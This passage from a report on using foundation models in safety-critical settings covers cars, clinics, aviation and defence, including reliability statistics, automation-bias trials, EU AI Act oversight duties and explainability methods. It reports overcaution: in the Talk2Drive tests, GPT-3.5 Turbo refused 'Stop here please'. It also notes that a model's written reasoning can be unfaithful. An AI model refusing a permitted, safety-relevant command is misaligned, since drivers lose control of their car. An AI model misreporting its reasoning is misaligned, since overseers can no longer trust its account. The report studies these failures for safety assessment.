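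A target for cars applies to the whole vehicle, so the model can fail more often if another part catches its errors. If a separate speed-based block stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, the model could produce one every 10,000 hours and the car would still meet the easier target of 10⁻⁷. Testers could support that rate with about 30,000 failure-free hours (3 million if the car had to meet 10⁻⁹), provided that the block and the model do not tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli found such independence hard to justify even for programs written by separate teams. It is less plausible still when a language model checks a copy of itself, so a block that reads the speedometer gives more protection than a second prompt asking the model whether it is sure. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that safety layers built on the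 same model have linked failures.

Testers can also save time because a voice assistant receives few inputs, unlike a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could establish very low failure rates for a slow system if each test ran much faster than real use. If drivers gave two safety-relevant commands an hour, 30 million hours of use would include 60 million commands. If each command took three seconds to process, 1,000 copies of the model could process them all in about two days.

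Someone would then have to decide whether each response was right. At 30 seconds per response, this would take people 500,000 hours, so testers would probably use another model as the judge. The organisers of the DeepTest competition compared several language models as judges on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. The one they chose, for its balance of quality, speed and cost, scored 0.824 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. A better judge is surely possible today, but it would have to miss almost no errors to support a claim about one failure in tens of millions. *TAME* points out that a judge with an unknown bias also voids the statistical guarantee.

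A conversational model breaks several other conditions of the calculation:

- Trials within a conversation are not independent, since each answer depends on what came before.
- The failure rate may not stay constant, because the vendor may update the model or its memory may change.
- The test cases seldom follow the operational profile.
- A record built up under human review describes the wrong situation if the system will later act alone, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out.

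The usual safety calculation allows for randomness in the model's answers as long as the probability of failure stays the same.

Newer statistical methods relax some of these conditions, the simplest by using prior knowledge. After n failure-free hours and with no other information, there is only about an even chance of another n failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same test makes another 10n failure-free hours likely. A manufacturer can then start with a small fleet, wait for a year of good results and expand. But the method depends on that initial confidence, which engineers normally get by examining the design. Without it, the manufacturer would be using its first customers to gather the evidence. The safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises this use of operating experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby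 agree with him when there was no justified confidence beforehand.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed their method for language models. It weights each type of task by how often users will request it, and uses results on one task to help estimate the failure rate on closely related ones. It works with a range of plausible prior beliefs about the failure rate, rather than a single one, and shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. It also estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, which is closer to what a carmaker needs than an average score. But the method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, and its developers say that long conversations and agents with memory need a different approach. A carmaker could meet the assumption by clearing the assistant's memory after every command, but drivers could then no longer follow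 up an earlier command with "a bit warmer".

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points to another method that estimates how many responses a model will give before an unsafe one. The method does not assume a particular distribution of failures, but testers still have to find prompts that resemble those in real use. More refined statistics can make better use of the available evidence, but cannot replace evidence about how the model is used that nobody has collected.

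### Spoken commands in Talk2Drive

Talk2Drive is an open-source system from Purdue University that lets a driver control a car by speech. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribes the driver's words, and a language model uses the text to choose a command that the car's computer can run. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026), a safety researcher at the University of York warns that turning spoken instructions into car movements could be extremely dangerous, because the technology offers almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on.

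Feakins and colleagues, from York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested the system with four language models. They spoke 30 commands to each model, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking, through a laptop microphone with noise cancellation. They timed the responses and compared each command the model chose with the one chosen by a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Mean delay (seconds) | Worst delay (seconds) | Agreement with keyword rules |
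|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (language model only) | 105.1 | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

Unless marked otherwise in the table, the delays are measured from speech to command. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 57 metres during GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean delay, 164 metres during Claude's worst and more than three kilometres during Gemini's worst. A few seconds hardly matter when a driver asks the car to find a parking space, but when the driver asks it to brake, the worst delay matters more than the mean because the driver cannot know in advance how long the delay will be.

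Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason in intermediate steps before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They also gave up on testing Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow. Two models from one company in one configuration are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the result shows that a carmaker has to measure the slowest responses of the model it intends to use.

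In the intersection scenario, three of the four models responded to "Stop here please" by choosing the stop command, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with the request. Feakins and colleagues treat this as over-refusal, a known side effect of training models to turn down harmful requests, though a single response cannot establish the cause. Refusing is usually the cautious choice for a chatbot, but in a moving car it may mean that the car drives on. Behaviour that a developer encouraged for safety can therefore create a hazard when the model is used in a vehicle. The researchers add that ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, devotes only a few short sections to such conflicts between a model's behaviour and what people intend.

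Transcription caused other problems. On average, Whisper got between 9% and 17% of the words wrong, depending on the run. It transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as a sentence in Welsh, but GPT-5.2 still chose the expected exit command. In Claude's run, Whisper returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude chose to change to the left lane. Testing the language model with correct transcripts would have missed this error, and so would checking only that the output was a valid command.

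The agreement figures are limited evidence of how well the models understand drivers, because the keyword program can itself be wrong. For "Please speed up", the program selected a change to the left lane. All four models did the same, so each was scored as matching on an action the driver had not asked for. A mismatch could equally mean that a model had interpreted the driver better than the program did. Each model was also tested on separate live readings of the commands, and GPT-5.2 had the highest agreement despite the worst average transcription. The figures therefore cannot be used to determine which model understands drivers best.

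Thirty commands are also too few to estimate how often failures occur. In the examples the researchers printed, three of the models refused no command, including to stop. But even if 30 randomly chosen commands had produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Feakins and colleagues chose their commands deliberately and present the test as proof that such failures can happen. They do not estimate how often they would. Newer models have since replaced those they tested. The replacements may be faster and may stop when asked, but a carmaker would have to repeat the tests on the version it installs to establish both.

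## Whether a human check can be relied on for safety

Deployers who cannot show that a foundation model is reliable enough often rely on a qualified person to review its output and catch errors before they take effect. This assumes that the person notices when an output is wrong and has information independent of the model to judge it by. The person also needs enough time, the skill to do the task unaided, and the authority and will to overrule the machine. The check fails if any of these is missing. For example, a driver may know that the doors should stay locked at speed but have no time to stop the car from opening them.

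### How much error a check removes

Suppose that a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Let *m* be the chance that the person accepts a wrong output, and *r* the chance that the person rejects a right one and does something wrong instead. If the person then corrects every wrong output they reject, the team's error rate is

*em* + (1 − *e*)*r*

The first term counts the model's errors that the person misses, and the second counts the errors the person adds. Appropriate reliance means keeping both *m* and *r* low.

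The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Assume that an unaided person would be wrong in 4% of cases.

| Model's error rate (*e*) | Right outputs rejected (*r*) | Wrong outputs accepted (*m*) | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 60% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 60% | 3.2% |

The team does better than either the person or the model alone when the person is attentive (*m* = 10%). When the person is inattentive (*m* = 60%), the team does worse than the unaided person and barely better than the unchecked model. The team and the unaided person perform equally well when *m* is about 42%.

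The third row shows why a better model may not make a safer team. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people accepted more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. If the model's error rate fell from 5% to 2% but *m* rose from 10% to 60% as a result, the team's error rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%. There would then be fewer errors without the check, because in every 100 cases the person would make about two right outputs wrong and correct fewer than one wrong output.

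The formula assumes that people correct every wrong output they reject, but a physician may sense that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. If people corrected only half of the wrong outputs they rejected, the error rate in the first row would almost double, to about 4.7%. The formula also counts all errors alike, although rejecting good advice may lead to one extra blood test and accepting bad advice may lead to a death. A hospital could reasonably tolerate a higher *r* to get a lower *m*.

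### Physicians advised by language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Researchers can measure errors of commission by planting wrong advice and seeing who follows it.

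*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate such output critically.

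Physicians in the group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, accuracy fell by about 37 points in the cases that had them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. This is a rough estimate from a small trial, but it suggests an *m* far above 10%.

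The trial cannot be used to predict how many misdiagnoses a real assistant would cause, since few physicians would keep using one that was wrong half the time. Physicians might be less watchful with a more accurate assistant. Because both groups took the course, the trial shows that the training was not enough to protect them, but not whether it helped.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to lower *m*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three language models of different families,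 so the physicians got a second opinion as well as a reminder to pay attention. Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves, so the benefit could be smaller for mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls sobering for supporters of human-AI collaboration. Because physicians gained so little from the model's better answers, the human check in this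 trial removed more right answers than wrong ones.

These were all written cases, with the relevant facts already selected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from such cases or from similarly structured tasks. Evidence from real patients is less alarming but harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

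### A model that reviews the clinician

In Kenya, AI Consult reverses the usual order by commenting on what the clinician has already written. The clinician therefore forms a view before seeing the advice, using information that did not come from the model.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to it. The tool showed a green tick if it found no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

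Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI and Penda each employed several of its authors, though the blind ratings limit how much this could have affected the error counts.

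The clinicians did not always heed the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last comment on some part of the visit was still a red alert. For comparison, it also ran the tool invisibly for the clinicians without access. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts, although Penda's reviewers judged most of the alerts good. Their rate fell substantially after Penda started coaching them, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told them how their rates compared with their peers'.

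The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues introduced no such incentives, and its clinicians often failed to act on valid alerts. An expert panel judged that they were justified in following or not following the advice in only 284 of 1,000 cases. In the formula's terms, the main weakness in these clinics was closer to *r* than to *m*, so a safety argument that covered only automation bias would have missed it.

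### Older AI and simulated advisers

The strongest figures for automation bias come from studies that did not use foundation models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the 30% error rate in the last 40 is high for a product, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to apparent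 AI advice than about any deployed detector.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on it. The bias levelled off among people with the most experience.

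Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They looked only at the easier rounds, because the harder ones sometimes hid one of the identifying features completely, so participants could not check the advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and members of the public in 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public sample.

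These percentages are the closest the study comes to measuring *m*, but they are probably too low. They leave out participants who had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Participants also had to commit to an answer first, which many AI assistants do not require. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped the cadets do better, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two options. The statistical comparison adjusts for this difference, but someone who cannot recognise the aircraft cannot check a machine's identification of it.

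Both under-reliance and over-reliance on automated systems matter in war. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials have suggested over-reliance on AI as one possible cause of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

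The best evidence that people and AI can work together safely comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two of them read it. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

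The AI in this trial was a specialised detector for one kind of image, so its success does not carry over to a language model that comments on any illness. The trial's method can still be used to test such a model. It measured the cancers that the radiologists and the AI together found and missed, so the results included any effect of automation bias on the radiologists. The radiologists could also see the mammogram and judge a marked area without relying on the AI's account of it.

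### Time and situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People tend to lose it when they only watch a machine work. Tsamados and colleagues describe this as the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a person who has not been taking part is slow to see that something is wrong, or sees it but cannot work out what to do. They call it part of a vicious cycle in which operators lose practice and become complacent, so they intervene badly when the machine fails, and organisations respond by automating more.

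In cars, the time available for a human check depends partly on whether the system detects that it needs help. *Highly automated driving* describes a simulator study of Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. Drivers could read a text on a side screen while the car was driving. When the car could not handle a situation, they had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 250 metres in that time. A driver who responds in time may still not know which lane is clear. A spoken explanation from a language model might help, but GPT-5.2 had an average delay of 3.1 seconds in the Talk2Drive tests, so more than a third of the eight seconds would pass before the driver heard anything.

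Level 2 systems steer and brake while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road, and they may fail without warning the driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash in December 2022 in which a car using such a system approached a construction zone on a well-lit urban expressway. The car gave no warning, braked and steered too late, and hit an engineering vehicle. The researchers say the driver relied too much on the system. The driver made an error of omission, failing to act when the system gave no alert, rather than following bad advice from it.

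A realistic test of such failures has to let drivers get used to a working system first. In the simulator studies in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, the critical failure came only in each participant's last drive, after about 19 minutes. The car did not respond to either a 10 km/h speed limit or a construction barricade in its lane. A test that introduced the failure in the first few minutes would measure new users when they are most alert, and could make the human check look more reliable than it is.

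Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers, but they must stay attentive for longer. According to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, their shifts regularly exceed six hours, and their attention can fail both in quiet periods and when workload suddenly rises. They may also respond more slowly when automation handles routine tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, considers AI that predicts aircraft trajectories and recommends ways to avoid collisions. Such a system can solve one conflict and create another, or lack information that the controller has. It also spares controllers the effort of working out the trajectories in their heads, but a controller who has not done this has less to compare the recommendation with.

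None of these transport systems was a foundation model, but timing has also caused problems for a language model in the clinic. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first considered running AI Consult only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to change the plan. Penda therefore made the tool run whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. After the launch, heavy use slowed the tool and its advice again came late, so engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also had to change their habits, because they wrote up visits after the patient had collected the medicine.

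### Skill

Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, would gradually weaken the human check, because a person who can no longer do a task well is also less able to tell when a machine has done it badly. Nobody would notice this from day-to-day results as long as the machine kept working.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which some doctors now use AI to highlight possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covered 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. It compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.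 A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in workload or patient mix.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The before and after rates did not differ significantly after adjustment, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the tool. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

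The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, and may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. Three of the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so a decline among them would be hard to detect.

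Both studies used specialised image detectors, and their results may not apply to language models. The Kenyan evidence tentatively suggests the opposite. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which clinicians with AI Consult initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have learned from the tool to avoid mistakes, or learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts. To tell which, Penda would have to withdraw the tool temporarily and have physicians review the care that clinicians gave without it. Airlines and hospitals that depend on human checks could do the same periodically to detect any decline in unaided performance before the machine fails.

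### Authority and the will to overrule

A person may notice an error and have time to act, but still let it pass. Habli and colleagues warn that people in some organisations lack the psychological safety to disagree with an AI system, meaning they fear the consequences of speaking up. A junior clinician who wrongly overrules the tool has to explain why, but can point to the tool after wrongly following it.

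Organisations can also push people to comply too much. Kahn and colleagues note that military procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The resulting errors would not be automation bias in the individual, and training individuals would not prevent them. Penda's coaching had a milder version of this problem. Ranking clinicians by how many visits they left in red gives them as much reason to act on bad alerts as on good ones. In the randomised trial, the experts found 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who rightly ignored one of those would have looked worse by Penda's measure. A fairer measure would also credit justified refusals, but somebody would have to review a sample of alerts to identify them.

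### The human oversight duty in EU law

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

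- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

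A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, these duties cover fairly well the premises that overseers can notice errors and have authority. They do much less to address whether overseers have time and keep their skills over the years. The law requires independent confirmation mainly for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

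The evidence suggests that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is not enough. The Pakistani physicians had been taught to evaluate a model's output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The article requires oversight to be effective but sets no limit on how many wrong outputs the overseer may accept. A provider could meet the listed requirements with a warning, a training module and an override button without measuring *m*. A cautious provider would plant known errors in a realistic trial, as the Pakistani researchers did, and report how many the overseers caught.

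The duty applies unevenly across transport, medicine and defence. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers many medical devices that contain AI. For cars and aircraft, it leaves the detailed requirements to those sectors' own laws, which are meant to take its oversight rules into account. It excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

The duty does not yet apply. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses it lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, sector rules and the organisations that deploy these systems mostly determine whether anyone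 tests the human check.

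## Explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces

Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly. An engineer can find out why a conventional door-lock controller refused a command by reading the rule in its code. A foundation model contains no such rule, so people have to find other ways to explain its output, and an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a pilot.

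### Model, explanation and interface

Kong and colleagues found that writers on explainable AI use its basic terms inconsistently. Their paper separates three layers. Model explainability is how far people can understand the model, either because its structure is simple enough to read or because they can analyse it after training. An explanation is the resulting information a user receives, as text, speech, an image or a graph. The explainable interface presents that information in a form that suits the task and user. AI researchers mainly work on the first layer and data scientists on the second, while the third also needs designers and cognitive scientists.

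Suppose a car's assistant refuses to unlock the doors. An analysis of the model might show that the refusal depended on the speed reading. The explanation could then be "The doors stay locked while the car is moving", and the interface could speak it once the driver has finished changing lanes. The analysis, the explanation and the interface can each fail separately. The analysis might attribute the refusal to the speed reading when it actually depended on the word "dog" in the request. The explanation might misstate the analysis, or the interface might show a correct explanation on a screen while the driver is watching the road.

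The interface also needs information about the user. Kong and colleagues list fatigue, distraction, attention and workload among the states that cameras, eye trackers and other sensors could estimate. The interface would then show only the key points to an operator who is concentrating hard, and might use a sound or a vibration for a distracted one. They add that existing studies mostly treat each detection task in isolation, which limits how well a system can recognise the user's state. A mistaken estimate would create a new hazard, for instance if the interface classified a tired pilot as alert and displayed a page of detail.

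EASA calls the capability "explainability" and the information an "explanation". It defines a system as explainable if it can give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This definition covers all three of Kong's layers, since detail and timing depend on the interface. A supplier who advertises an "explainable" model may mean only that specialists can analyse it, which would not meet EASA's definition if the crew got nothing usable in time.

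### What each audience needs

EASA divides explainability into two types. Operational explainability serves end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to know how the system reached a result while they can still act on it. Development and post-operation explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want far more detail about the system's inner workings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) treats development and post-operation explainability as separate types. This separation makes sense because a developer can try new inputs at will, while an investigator has to work out what happened on one occasion.

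Engineers need to learn which inputs drive which outputs, where the model stops being reliable, and what biases it has picked up from its data. Certifiers need much of the same information to judge whether the model has unintended behaviour. Both groups can spend weeks on this, and they need explanations of both the whole model and single outputs.

Investigators need records above all. EASA expects recording to start no later than the AI system does, and to capture enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs. The records should also show when communication between the user and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. On an aircraft, the records have to survive a crash. For a language model, a complete record would include the instructions, the retrieved documents, the full conversation and the exact model version.

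EASA considers an explanation relevant to end users only if they can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. "I recommend Lyon because it is the best option" would fail this test. A better explanation might give the system's goal, the factors and trade-offs behind the recommendation, and the sources of its data. Sources matter because two pilots may not realise that their weather information comes from different places.

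The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the user's expertise and the time available. A system needs to tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, an explanation may not be useful until afterwards. Pilots can also work out some reasons for themselves from what they learned about the system in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

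EASA asks for specific operational explainability only from Level 1B upwards, because existing rules on display design are enough for a system that only gathers or analyses information. Its paper for the September 2026 conference adds that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Kong and colleagues distinguish technically proficient users, such as pilots and operators of advanced military systems, from end users without specialised knowledge, a group that would include most drivers. An explanation that works for pilots may therefore need rewriting for drivers.

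The deployer often has to do that rewriting with information from someone else. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a document called an explanation card that could help providers meet this duty, and suggests that deployers could use what providers supply to explain the output to end users.

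### How the main methods work

For high-risk uses, Kong and colleagues favour models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, because an explanation produced afterwards may not match what the model computed. Nobody can read a large foundation model this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers (weights), which the vendor of a closed model keeps private. Deployers therefore mostly have to choose among five methods of explaining the output. The times below are rough and depend on the model.

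| Method | Input | Output | Time | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A request and the model's answer | A score for each part of the request | Seconds to hours | Only for the gradient version |
| Counterfactual | A request and a different answer to aim for | A small change to the request that produces that answer | Seconds to hours, depending on the search | No |
| Citation | A question and a set of documents | An answer with links to passages | Often little more than the answer itself | No |
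| Written reasoning | A request | Steps or reasons in ordinary language | Seconds to minutes | No, but the vendor may hide the steps |
| Tracing of features and circuits | A request and the model's internal activity | A map of internal features and their influence on the answer | Long preparation, then often hours of expert work | Yes |

**Feature attribution** measures how much each part of the input affected the output. The gradient version calculates how a tiny change in each part would change the probability of the answer. It is fast but needs the model's weights. A deployer without them can remove one part at a time and rerun the model. For notes with ten findings, this takes eleven runs, or about half a minute at three seconds each. The result can mislead if either of two findings would have been enough for the recommendation, because removing just one changes nothing and both score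 zero.

SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, deals with this by using the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the effect of adding a finding over every order in which the findings could be added. With *n* findings, the score of finding *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* ranges over every set of the other findings, including the empty set, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the recommendation when the model is given only the findings in *S*. Two findings that would each have been enough alone now score one half each. An exact calculation for ten findings needs 1,024 runs, which would take about 51 minutes if done one after another, so software usually samples some of the combinations. If a closed model does not report probabilities, the deployer also has to repeat each run to estimate them.

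**A counterfactual** is a changed version of a case that would have led to a different answer. Kong and colleagues cite a proposal by Sandra Wachter and others to explain decisions with counterfactuals, without examining the model's internal workings, so that people can understand a decision, contest it and see what would have to change for a different outcome. A careless search for counterfactuals can produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant two-year-old. Kong and colleagues also report that existing counterfactual algorithms of this kind lack a basis in causal theory. A counterfactual about a patient's temperature shows how the model responds to different notes, so a physician should not read it as a claim about the disease.

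Citations usually come from retrieval, in which software finds passages and the model links its answer to them. The reader can open a passage and check whether it supports the claim. A supporting passage does not prove that the model got its answer there, because the model may have relied on its training and attached a suitable link.

A model can write out its reasoning before or after its answer, but only reasoning written first can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates the answer. Even this reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. It also takes time to generate, and some vendors show only a summary of it.

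**Tracing** examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces internally while processing text. In one method that Kong and colleagues describe, researchers collect examples of a concept and find the direction in the activations that corresponds to it. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all mention drug allergies. They then trace a circuit, a chain of features that influence one another and finally the answer, and test it by suppressing a feature and rerunning the model. The second network reproduces the original activations only approximately, so the circuit may miss part of what the model did.

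The company that runs AI Consult on GPT-4o could use every method except gradients and tracing, which would require OpenAI's help. The methods available to it may not be enough for some users. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading would rule out closed foundation models, and probably open ones too, since current tracing covers only part of their processing. EASA's relevance test is easier to meet because the explanation only has to let the user judge the result.

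### One recommendation explained in four ways

In an invented case, a physician sees a three-year-old who has had a cough and fever for three days. The notes record 44 breaths a minute, a negative malaria test and no signs of severe illness. The local guideline counts 40 breaths a minute or more as fast at this age. The clinical assistant recommends oral amoxicillin for pneumonia, and its deployer can explain this as follows:

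- Feature attribution gives the breathing rate the highest score and the cough the second highest.
- A counterfactual shows that at 36 breaths a minute the assistant would have recommended home care without an antibiotic.
- A citation links to the guideline's page on cough in young children.
- The written reasoning is that cough and fast breathing without signs of severe illness indicate non-severe pneumonia, for which amoxicillin is the first choice.

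| Explanation | Physician | Regulator | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
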